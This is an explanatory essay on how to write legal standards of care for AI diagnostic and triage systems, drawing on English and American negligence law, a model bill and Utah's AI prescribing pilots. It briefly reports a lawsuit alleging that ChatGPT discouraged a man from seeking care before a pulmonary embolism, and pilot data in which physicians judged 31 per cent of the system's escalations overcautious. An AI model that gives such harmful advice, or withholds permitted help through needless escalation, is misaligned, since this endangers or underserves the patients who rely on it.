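# How to write clinical standards of care for AI diagnostic and triage systems

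## What a medical standard of care is and which AI systems need one

A medical standard of care is the level of care that law or a profession requires of those who treat patients in given circumstances. Falling below it is a breach, for which a court may award damages and a licensing board may impose discipline. Courts and professions developed these standards for people, but hospitals, clinics and technology companies now run AI systems that do part of the same work. Some read scans for signs of disease, and others triage patients, which means sorting them by how urgently they need attention. A standard of care for such a system specifies in advance how well the system must perform and when it must escalate a case, or pass it to a clinician.

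A lawsuit in California shows what a court would have to work out from scratch without a written standard of care. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He alleges, as CBS News reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026), that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill quickly. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals. To rule on the case, a judge would need to know what Winters typed and what the chatbot replied, whether a competent nurse or doctor given the same description would have sent him to an emergency department, whether going sooner would have spared him the injury, and whether anyone owed him that level of care.

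### Negligence and the question of breach

Those questions correspond to the four elements of negligence, the branch of law under which most injured patients sue. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury amounts to real harm. A doctor takes on the duty by starting to treat someone. Duty will rarely be in doubt when a hospital runs an AI system on its own patients, but it may be the main dispute when a company's chatbot answers strangers. The patient must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

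In a negligence claim, the standard of care determines whether the defendant breached their duty. A bad outcome does not prove a breach. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a study of English law, explains that the law penalises unreasonable choices, which may or may not be the wrong ones. The test is also objective, so a newly qualified surgeon gets no allowance for inexperience. In ordinary accident cases, such as a fall on a wet supermarket floor, judges weigh the size of the risk, the seriousness of the possible harm, the burden of taking precautions and the social value of the activity. Few judges can do this for a choice between two drugs, so courts turn to the medical profession for the answer. English and American courts have debated how far to defer to the profession for most of a century.

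### The English test: Bolam and Bolitho

In 1954 doctors at Friern Hospital in London treated a patient named Bolam for depression with electro-convulsive therapy, which induces a seizure by passing a current through the brain. The convulsions threw him off the couch and fractured his hip. According to PolyU's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a teaching summary of the case, Bolam complained that the doctor gave him no relaxant drug, did not arrange adequate restraint in its place, and did not warn him of the risk. Doctors disagreed about these precautions. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* reports that several experts testified that a significant part of the profession opposed both relaxants and restraint, and that many doctors believed holding a patient down could make a fracture more likely. In 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows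 "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors would do otherwise, and the jury found for the hospital.

Taken alone, that direction would let any defendant escape liability by finding a few respectable colleagues who do the same thing. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, prevented this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in St Bartholomew's Hospital with breathing trouble in January 1984. The registrar responsible for him did not come when nurses called her. His breathing failed, his heart stopped and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. The hospital admitted that her absence was negligent but disputed that it had caused the harm. Only a breathing tube would have saved him, and the registrar said she would not have inserted one even if she had come. The claim therefore depended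 on whether failing to insert the tube would itself have been a breach, and the experts disagreed about that.

Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept a body of medical opinion merely because qualified people hold it. The opinion must have "a logical basis", and where a decision involves risks and benefits, the experts must have weighed them. The defence experts' view met this test and the family lost, but a judge may now reject a common practice that nobody can defend with reasons.

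Neither case concerned the reading of an image, which is what a great deal of diagnostic AI does. The High Court, in *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020), drew attention to the difference. Two doctors may recommend different treatments and both be reasonable. A reading of a scan is usually right or wrong, with no risks and benefits to weigh. The leading authority on such "pure diagnosis" cases is the Court of Appeal's *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), and it bears more closely on AI than Bolam does. Laboratory screeners had reported cervical smears from three women as negative, and all three went on to develop cancer. The judges broke the problem into three questions:

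1. What was on the slide?
2. Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a reasonably competent screener who did see it have called the slide negative?

The court decides the first question as a matter of fact, even if the experts disagree. The other two questions concern competence. The experts agreed that four or five groups of cells on Mrs Penney's slide looked abnormal, though the defence experts thought a screener might be excused for calling the slide negative. The judges rejected that view because the experts had also accepted that a screener should call a slide negative only with "absolute confidence" and should otherwise refer it to a more senior colleague.

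This reasoning still fits awkwardly with Bolam. In a 2017 case that the High Court discussed at length in Brady, Mr Justice Kerr said that he would have preferred to drop Bolam for pure diagnosis, since two experts who read the same scan in opposite ways cannot both be right, but he considered himself bound by Penney. In practice, a defendant in an English court must still produce an opinion that survives logical scrutiny, and that opinion is harder to defend when an image was misread.

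### The American rule and its revision

In most American accident cases, a trade's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a jury may still find that practice careless. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a gale that weather broadcasts had forecast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, and few owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand found against the owner, reasoning that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

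For most of the twentieth century, courts did not apply this rule to medicine. As Peters (2024) explains in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, they treated physicians' customary practice as the standard itself, not just as evidence of it. They reasoned that lay jurors cannot judge medical methods and that doctors, unlike tug owners, put the people they serve ahead of profit. In 2017 the Wisconsin Supreme Court even upheld a ruling that customary care needs no scientific proof that it works.

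The best-known exception is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington State Supreme Court decided in 1974. A 32-year-old woman lost her sight to glaucoma that her ophthalmologists had not tested her for. They had followed the custom of their specialty, which was not to test patients under 40 routinely because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court still found them negligent. Other courts did not follow the decision. Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (2025) quotes the official commentary on the newest restatement of the law, which calls the decision "anomalous".

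Peters, who advised the drafters of that restatement and argues for it, thinks the custom rule protects outdated practice and puts doctors who adopt better methods early at legal risk. Fifteen years after a major study had shown that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of yearly tests, so a doctor who skipped them was following custom. He answers the worry about jurors with research showing that doctors win half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think the patient should have won. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had already expressly rejected reliance on custom, and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" test.

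*Torts: Medical Malpractice Is Approved* (2024) reports that the American Law Institute approved its first volume on medical malpractice in May 2024. The institute is a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and courts often follow its "Restatements" but don't have to. Section 5 of the approved draft measures a provider's conduct by what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable circumstances. Those circumstances include the patient's condition, the state of medical knowledge, the available resources and anything the provider has told the patient or the public about its own skill. Under early drafts, customary practice presumptively set the standard. Lawyers for patients objected, and the drafters removed the presumption in January 2024, though according to Peters the commentary still describes prevailing practice as "usually" competent.

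The text becomes law in a state only if that state's courts or legislature adopt it, as Kaye and Appelbaum (2025) explain in *Medical Malpractice*. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. Still, the two countries' standards have become similar. In both, the profession defines competent care, and a court may reject that definition if it is out of date or nobody can justify it.

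Custom offers little help in drafting a standard for an AI system that hospitals installed last year, and the custom around a widely sold product may reflect good marketing as much as good medicine. A draft that says "perform as such systems generally perform" would repeat the mistake that Hand found in the tug trade. It is safer to state what competent peers would accept and give the reasons, so that a court can test them. It is harder to decide who counts as a "similar provider" to a machine, and the answer determines the comparator, which is the person, practice or system against which the machine's conduct is measured.

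### Authorisation, guidelines and hospital policy

Some of the documents that already accompany medical AI resemble a standard of care. One is the device authorisation, a regulator's permission to market a system for an intended use, meaning the task, patients and setting for which the developer (the organisation that builds it) has tested it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it. The regulator assesses the product before it is used on most of its patients, and does not judge whether anyone later uses it sensibly in a particular case. Berz treats authorisation as a precondition in English and European law. Using an unauthorised device may be strong evidence of breach, but authorisation does not make every use of the device reasonable. For example, a chest X-ray system authorised for adults is still an authorised device when a hospital runs it on infants,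 but infants are outside its intended use.

A clinical guideline is a professional body's advice on how to manage a condition. Courts treat it as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the standard itself. A hospital policy tells the staff of one institution what to do, and the institution can change it whenever it chooses. A policy may require more than the law does, but not less. If a hospital's rules allow a system to close cases that no competent clinician would close, the rules themselves fall below the standard of care.

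### Whose conduct the standard governs

Several parties share responsibility for any AI output. In the autumn of 2026, the American Medical Association issued a brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for a society of American surgeons, similarly divides risks into those that come from the system, the clinician who uses it and the institution that deploys it. A standard can address developers, clinicians or institutions, but it will be hard to enforce if it mixes up their responsibilities.

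Rules for the clinician concern when to consult the system and how far to trust it. Doctors may accept its output without adequate checking, a tendency called automation bias, or dismiss a correct warning. Berz argues that a doctor is not negligent for declining to follow a system just because it outperforms the average physician. The institution must also have endorsed the system, and the doctor must have enough information about it to judge the case at hand.

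Rules for the operator (the hospital, clinic or company that runs the system) cover selecting, installing and monitoring the system and training staff. Operators already face many requirements. The National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI and considers 20 of them legally necessary. Operators also have to watch for drift, which is a change in the system's performance as patients, equipment or software change.

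The remaining question is whether the system's own output was good enough given the information it had. This is the main subject here, though some lawyers would object to it. Berz argues that most medical AI supplements a clinician's judgment rather than replacing it, and that a human being should remain legally accountable. Software also can't be sued. But a standard for the system's conduct need not make the system a legal person. Courts can use the standard to judge the output, while the developer or operator answers for failures through product liability, licensing or negligence. Without such a standard, a court has trouble judging even the clinician, because it can't say whether a radiologist was reasonable to rely on an output until it knows what a sound system would have produced. Where no clinician saw the case, the court has mostly the system's conduct to examine.

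Penney is a partial precedent. The screener in that case had no training to diagnose cancer and had one narrow task, which the trial judge described as observing and recording. The court required the competence expected of a screener, which is well below that of a pathologist. The screener chose from a fixed set of permitted reports and had to escalate in case of doubt. One could write much the same specification for a machine. The analogy fails where the court relies on training and ordinary human ability to decide what a screener could have noticed, because software may miss things that any person would see, and may also detect things that no person could.

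### From advice to unsupervised action

The more an AI system does before a person checks its work, the more demanding its standard of care must be. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the FDA adapted a related international framework in 2019. It grades medical software by how serious the patient's condition is and by whether the software's information informs clinical management, drives it, or is used directly to treat or diagnose. These criteria measure how important the output is, but a drafter also needs to know who checks it.

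AI can be used at three levels in screening mammography. At the advisory level, software marks suspicious areas and a radiologist reads every image. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and by 2016 such software was used for 92 per cent of American screening mammograms, according to *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* (Jorstad, 2020). The advice may change few diagnoses. In one study that Jorstad cites, radiologists changed their diagnosis in 100 of 4,191 cases after consulting the software. At the next level, the system decides the order in which radiologists read the images. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, but the woman at the bottom of the list waits longer, and nobody reviewed the decision to put her there. At the highest level, the system reports a mammogram as normal and no radiologist opens it. Such a system is autonomous, meaning that its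 decision takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case.

Triage follows the same steps. When a patient describes a changing mole on a general practice's website, the system may suggest a level of urgency to a nurse who reads the request at once. It may put the request in the routine queue, where the nurse finds it the following week. Or it may tell the patient that the mole can wait and close the request. The second arrangement appears supervised but can do nearly as much damage as the third. Pulse, a British magazine for general practitioners, reported such a case from a national safety investigation into online consultation tools. A patient with a history of skin cancer sent a second online request that did not flag the history, the request went through as routine, and the diagnosis came late. This kind of failure can happen without AI, but an AI system at the same point in the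 process could repeat it across thousands of practices.

A drafter should classify a system by which of its outputs take effect before a clinician reviews them, even if it is marketed as having a "human in the loop". A clinician who approves a batch of reports without opening the images has not reviewed the reports. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose chatbot that tells a breathless man whether to go to hospital is doing triage. Its developer will say that the product is not a medical device, and Hashimoto and colleagues confirm that regulators have not evaluated such general systems for clinical decisions. A disclaimer should count for something, just as what a provider says about its own skill counts under the Restatement, but there seems to be little reason to treat it as decisive when the product then gives the advice anyway.

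### Counting errors

At every level of autonomy, the standard must specify how often the system may be wrong, which requires a few measures. The invented figures in this table describe 1,000 patients who report breathlessness to a system that either raises an alarm for pulmonary embolism or does not.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embolism | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| No embolism | 95 | 855 | 950 |
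| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90 per cent. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90 per cent. Yet only about a third of the alarms, 45 of 140, are correct, because only 50 of the 1,000 patients have an embolism.

Triage has its own terms for errors, based on urgency instead of disease. Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than the condition requires, and over-triage means assigning more. If patients who trigger the alarm go to the emergency department and the others go home, the five missed embolisms are under-triage. The 95 false alarms are only partly over-triage, since some of those patients may be having a heart attack and belong in the emergency department anyway.

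Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. If the developer sets the alarm to trigger more easily, the system might catch 48 of the 50 embolisms but raise 190 false alarms instead of 95 (these figures are also invented). Sensitivity would rise to 96 per cent and specificity would fall to 80. A single figure for "accuracy" hides this trade-off and is especially misleading for rare diseases. Jorstad reports that fewer than 5 in 1,000 women screened by mammography test positive for cancer, so a program that called every image normal would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would find no cancers.

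The judges in Penney had before them national standards from 1996, which expected screeners to detect 85 to 95 per cent of abnormal smears. Even a good laboratory would therefore miss some, and the Court of Appeal accepted that a mistake is not necessarily negligence. The health authority also warned that referring every doubtful slide would overwhelm the service, but this did not persuade the judges, because a missed cancer could kill while a false alarm usually meant a repeat test. The expected miss rate also did not excuse the screener who passed Mrs Penney's slide, on which the abnormality was visible. A standard for AI will need both a limit on the error rate and a rule for judging individual cases, since a system can stay within the limit and still miss a case that any competent reader would have caught.

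## Choosing whom the system is measured against

An error rate means little without something to compare it with. A triage system that sends home 3 in every 100 patients who needed emergency care may be doing better than the overworked clinic it replaced but worse than a good emergency physician. The choice of comparator determines whether that error rate meets the standard and whether a particular missed case is a breach.

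A drafter can measure the system against a reasonable clinician in the same specialty, the care patients actually receive, the best care available, or a reasonable AI system.

### Clinicians and ordinary practice

Courts already use the reasonable clinician as a standard. In each case, experts read the patient's record and testify about what a competent nurse or doctor would have done. To apply this standard to software, the drafter has to add two details.

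One choice is the specialty of the professional used for comparison. Telephone nurses, general practitioners and emergency physicians all advise people with chest pain on whether to go to hospital, with different levels of skill. In Penney, the Court of Appeal held a cervical screener to the standard of a screener because screening was the task. A standard for software can take the same approach by naming the task and then the professional who normally does it. A company that advertises an "AI doctor" will find it hard to argue that its system should be held to a nurse's standard.

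The standard must also specify what information the imagined clinician has. A doctor in a clinic can see that a patient is grey and sweating, while a chatbot has only what the patient types. But if the system is measured against what a clinician would have decided from the transcript alone, a system that never asked about chest pain will pass, because the transcript won't mention any. The imagined clinician should therefore work through the same channel as the system, whether text, telephone or image, but be free to ask more questions or insist on seeing the patient.

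Even with those details, a reasonable clinician is hypothetical and has no error rate. Anyone who wants a numerical limit must take it from the error rates of real doctors, which include mistakes by doctors who were tired or careless.

Comparing the system with ordinary practice is appealing because ordinary practice is the patient's real alternative. For someone facing a six-week wait for an appointment, the alternative to the software is that wait, not an attentive physician. But ordinary practice may be poor, as it was in the tug trade and in diabetes testing, and a system could match it by skipping the same precautions. This comparison also sets the lowest standard where care is worst, and often nobody has measured ordinary care well enough to say what that standard is.

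### The best care and other AI systems

The best care available might be a specialist with the full record and an hour to spend on the case. No court demands that of every doctor, and a system that falls short of it could still save lives in a town with no specialist. The best available care is more useful as a basis for deciding when to escalate. Where someone better qualified is available, as in Penney, the system should refer doubtful cases to them.

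The remaining option is to measure the system against other AI systems, a standard legal scholars have discussed under names such as the "reasonable computer". Software makes different mistakes from people, so a human comparator can be too lenient. A system could miss a faint tumour that every competing product detects and still meet the human standard, because no radiologist could see it. Comparison with other systems is also easy, since an expert witness could run the patient's scan through several rival products without the lawsuit biasing their results.

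However, such a standard does not rest on a profession's judgment. Under Bolam and Bolitho, a court can ask a responsible body of doctors for their reasons and reject bad ones. Matching outputs from five programs give the court no reasons to examine, and if the programs share an underlying model, they may also share its errors. The products change every few months, so the court would have to reconstruct which versions were on sale on the day in question. Most seriously, if a system missed a case that any nurse would have caught, its developer could defend the miss by showing that rival systems miss such cases too.

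Other AI systems should therefore be able to raise the standard but never lower it. If competing products would have caught a case, the developer should have to explain why its own did not. For each patient, the system should do at least as well as a reasonable clinician would, and its overall performance should at least match that measured in ordinary care.

### Two tests in one draft statute

ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* contains both a test of rates and a test of single acts. ALEC is an American organisation that circulates model bills to state legislators, and one of its members submitted this draft for debate. The bill would let a state license companies to run clinical AI, including unsupervised systems.

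Section 7(g) requires the regulator to publish benchmarks for aggregate performance, designed to ensure that accuracy and safety outcomes "meet or exceed the performance of a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The benchmarks may cover false positives and false negatives, real-world outcomes, results in subgroups of patients, and calibration (whether, for example, events given a 20 per cent chance happen about 20 per cent of the time). A company must meet the benchmarks to qualify for a licence and must report every year that its system still meets them.

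Under Section 8(a)(3), an individual act is within the company's scope of practice only if it meets the accepted standard of care for "the specific clinical task". That standard is again how a reasonable and prudent human provider would perform the task in a similar setting.

The two tests are worded almost identically but can give opposite results. Suppose 1,000 patients with real emergencies contact a triage service. Doctors would miss 50. The system misses 30, but nearly every doctor would have caught 10 of those 30. The table shows one way this could happen, with invented figures. A plain emergency is one that nearly every doctor recognises, such as crushing chest pain in a man of 60. An obscure emergency is one that a careful doctor could reasonably miss.

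| | Emergencies | Doctors miss | System misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 2 | 10 |
| Obscure | 100 | 48 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |

If the regulator bases its benchmark on the doctors' record, the system passes section 7(g), with a sensitivity of 97 per cent against their 95, but fails section 8(a)(3) ten times. Only plain misses look like negligence, and the doctors have 2 against the system's 10. A hospital that replaced the doctors with the system would therefore increase its legal exposure while becoming safer, because it would miss 20 fewer emergencies but commit five times as many breaches.

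The draft does not specify which section prevails. Read literally, it worsens the conflict because it treats the standard of care as a limit on scope of practice. A company whose system missed an obvious heart attack would have acted outside its licence, even though it held that licence because of its overall record.

### Whether the ten misses are breaches

The argument for calling these ten cases breaches is that each patient would almost certainly have gone to hospital if a doctor had taken the call. A clinician owes a duty of care to each patient separately, so saving other people with the same software does not defeat a widow's claim. Penney supports her claim, because the laboratory's expected miss rate was no excuse in that case either.

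The argument is stronger because software tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired doctor who overlooks a heart attack at four in the morning will probably recognise the next one, but software that misreads a certain description of a heart attack will tend to misread it again, at every site that runs the same version. At the invented rate, a million emergencies would include 10,000 of these plain misses. After the first few reports, the developer also knows about the flaw, and a court can apply ordinary principles to a decision to leave it in place. A single correction would help every site, which is a good reason for the law to make someone look for it. A standard based only on error rates gives a developer little reason to look if its system already does better than the doctors.

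The errors may also fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 patients write in Spanish. The system misses 12 of them and 18 of the other 900, while doctors would have missed 5 of the 100. The system's total is still 30, but it misses more than twice as many of the Spanish-writing patients as doctors would. Under the draft Act, the benchmarks "may" include subgroup performance. A standard of care should require it and apply the limit to each group separately. Some groups will still be too small to yield a reliable rate, so a rule about single acts may be the only protection for a patient with a rare condition or a rare combination of common ones.

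The opposing argument is that this punishes the safer option. If the cost of ten claims leads the hospital to bring back the doctors, 20 more patients will have their emergencies missed. Nobody sues over the 28 obscure cases that the system caught and doctors would have missed, so a court sees only the system's failures. Hindsight makes this more unfair, because experts who know that a patient died can easily say that any doctor would have seen the danger. Software also doesn't have careless moments. The human choice came earlier, when the developer released a system with a known pattern of errors, and that choice may have been entirely reasonable.

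The hindsight problem is manageable. The draft Act already requires judgment on the information reasonably available at the time, whatever the later diagnosis. An expert could also mix the disputed record with routine ones, show them to twenty clinicians who do not know the outcomes, and count how many would have sent the patient to hospital, so that a claim about what "nearly every doctor" would have done would rest on a measurement. The point about careless moments has less force because the legal test is objective.

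The worry about driving out a safer system is more serious. But it concerns what a breach should cost and who should pay, and a legislature can adjust both without declaring that the care was acceptable. On balance the ten should count as breaches. No single one of them should be enough to take the system out of use, which is where the draft Act's wording about scope goes wrong. A clause along these lines would keep the two tests apart:

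> For each patient, the system must do at least what a reasonable [telephone triage nurse] would have done through the same channel, including asking further questions and escalating. Meeting the error limits in this standard is not a defence to a failure in an individual case, and such a failure does not by itself show that the system exceeds those limits.

### Utah's refill pilot

The choice of comparator has already caused a public dispute in Utah. The dispute is about prescribing, mostly renewals of existing prescriptions, so it is not direct evidence about diagnosis or triage. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with a licensing body to relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed such an agreement with Doctronic. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, reports that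 the company markets itself as an AI doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure for renewing a prescription. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the details against pharmacy dispensing records. It then asks about the drug's effect, side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problems, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must escalate complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

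Supervision loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The agreement promises "clinical equivalency" with traditional care and says that reviewers will compare the system with "established clinical standards and physician decision-making patterns". The first is what doctors ought to do and the second is what they actually do, but the agreement does not specify which takes priority. The phase-one benchmarks, which have no minimum figures, are the share of requests the system approves, its rate of agreement with physicians, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy.

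In support of its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and telephone consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2 per cent. State officials later said the company's data showed a match with doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). If that figure came from the same study, it describes urgent care, not the renewal of long-term drugs. Agreement also has a weakness as a measure, because it counts every differing diagnosis against the system, even though expert reviewers judged the system's performance superior in 36.1 per cent of those cases.

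The pilot's first results came in May 2026 and covered five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal for 72 per cent of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the remaining 9 per cent, TechTarget reported, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all recommended renewals. The system escalated the other 28 per cent of requests. Physicians judged 69 per cent of these escalations appropriate and 31 per cent overcautious.

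So out of every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 renewals, the first physician accepted about 66, and about 2 remained that neither physician accepted. These numbers are encouraging for a new system, but they are limited evidence because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has since begun an independent review. The second reading could only raise the agreement rate, here from 91 to 97 per cent, because it took place only when the first physician disagreed with the system. Renewals that the first physician wrongly approved were not checked again.

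The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask a patient on a blood thinner about black stools, the record would show no sign of bleeding, and the physician might well agree with the renewal. An agreement rate cannot detect this omission, which is the transcript problem described earlier.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, adds a detail that may be more useful. Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians by the risk to the patient, and none rated worse than "minor-to-moderate". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

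The state's data sheet, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, calls overcaution, as in these escalations, "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may improve access for patients, but anyone drafting such an agreement can't assume that the 91 per cent still applies to the retuned system.

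### The medical board and the state

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot at once. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without that, they warned, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board was measuring the system against what a careful doctor should do. The American consumer group Public Citizen similarly argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal often needs individual judgment.

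The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that because a physician reviewed every refill, the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". That fairly describes phase one, but it relies on the physician's review to meet the standard. It does not show that the system would meet the standard once the physician stops checking each case, which was the board's concern. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective.

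The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer two weeks later in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Critics wanted the system to have each patient's full medical record before it renewed any prescription. The office agreed that a record with laboratory results and doctors' notes can support a better decision than a list of dispensed drugs. It then compared the system with care as actually delivered. Emergency doctors often prescribe without a full record, and covering physicians work through queues of refill requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the system to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels".

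The comparison is reasonable but limited, as the memorandum acknowledges. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember the customer. The patients in the pilot have chronic conditions, for which changes over time matter most. The office also concedes that national data on how closely doctors review refills are limited, so its baseline for ordinary care is partly a guess.

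The office also pointed out that for some patients the alternative is no renewal at all. About 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and published estimates link about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. As a compromise, the office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

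Part of the office's case for this compromise was that the approved drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum discusses kidney tests for people on metformin, a diabetes drug that was on the list, and its closing pages propose laboratory checks for several other drugs that remained there. Those pages set out screening rules drug by drug:

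- **Flecainide**, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with similar drugs.
- **Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel**, which prevent clots, should require questions about bleeding, neurological symptoms, interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. Patients should see a physician at about 90 days, and current laboratory results should be on file.
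- **Prednisone and similar steroids** should never renew autonomously as a short tapering course. Long-term prednisone users should see a physician at 60 days and every quarter after that.
- **Chlorthalidone**, a diuretic, should require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

These proposals set a higher standard than the care given in the hurried refill queue that the memorandum describes. In effect, the office used ordinary practice to decide whether the pilot could continue, and the standard of a careful clinician to decide what the system must do for a patient on a blood thinner. That is close to the division suggested above, although the memorandum does not present it that way.

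By October 2026 the state had removed flecainide, as well as butalbital, a headache drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state had also changed the condition for entering phase two. Originally, the whole pilot could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of drugs must reach 250 of its own, and the office must still approve the move. The change addresses the problem illustrated by the Spanish-speaking patients in the invented example, since a long run of easy blood-pressure renewals no longer counts as evidence of how well the system handles blood thinners. The pilot's original term ended that month, and any extension needed a new decision by the office.

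Bressman objects more broadly to letting companies define their own benchmarks, and wants common standards of readiness for clinical AI. The office replies that companies can only propose benchmarks, which it and the licensing body must approve and publish. Both descriptions fit the Doctronic agreement. The state approved and published the agreement's benchmarks, but they committed the company to very little because they contained no numbers.

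### Acne, and what carries over to diagnosis

Later agreements are more specific. In October 2026 Utah expanded its programme to first prescriptions, through an app from Nolla Health that diagnoses mild acne in adults and prescribes creams and gels. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. The system will then prescribe on its own for 500 more, with physicians reviewing its decisions daily. After that, physicians will check a weekly sample. The state's own account describes stricter rules in places, including approval by two physicians for each prescription at the start.

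Before supervision loosens, the state requires at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition that must block the prescription or escalate the case, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations, which would narrowly clear the agreement threshold.

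This combines a test of rates with a test of individual actions. Physicians may disagree with the system in 5 cases out of 100, but one missed pregnancy stops its progress. A drafter can do the same for triage by listing in advance the obvious emergencies that the system must never send home. The list will not cover every such case, since some of the ten misses in the invented example may be of a kind nobody predicted. A clean record can also rest on little evidence. If 30 of 300 patients should trigger a hard stop (again, invented numbers) and the system catches all 30, the usual 95 per cent confidence calculation still allows a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent.

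The argument over comparators applies to diagnosis almost unchanged. A hospital that wants software to read scans overnight will compare it with the tired junior doctor who reads them now, while the radiologists will compare it with a radiologist. The problem of the missing question also applies, at least where the system takes the patient's history.

Agreement with physicians is a sensible measure for decisions such as whether to renew a blood-pressure drug, on which two good doctors can often differ, but it transfers poorly to diagnosis. A scan either shows a clot or does not, as the High Court stressed in Brady, and a biopsy, a later scan or the patient's return to hospital may eventually show who was right. Where that evidence exists, a standard should measure the system against it and use agreement with doctors only as a stopgap.

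A diagnostic system also cannot always copy Utah's phases, because a review the next day may come too late to prevent serious harm. A physician who finds a mistake in yesterday's acne prescriptions can tell the patient to stop using the cream, but if a triage system sent home a patient with a pulmonary embolism, he may have died before the review.

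## Setting error limits for systems that read medical images

Medical images are a good place to start setting numerical limits because later tests often show whether a reading was correct, and researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of patients whose scans AI helped to read. Even so, a drafter can't just use a figure from a study as the limit.

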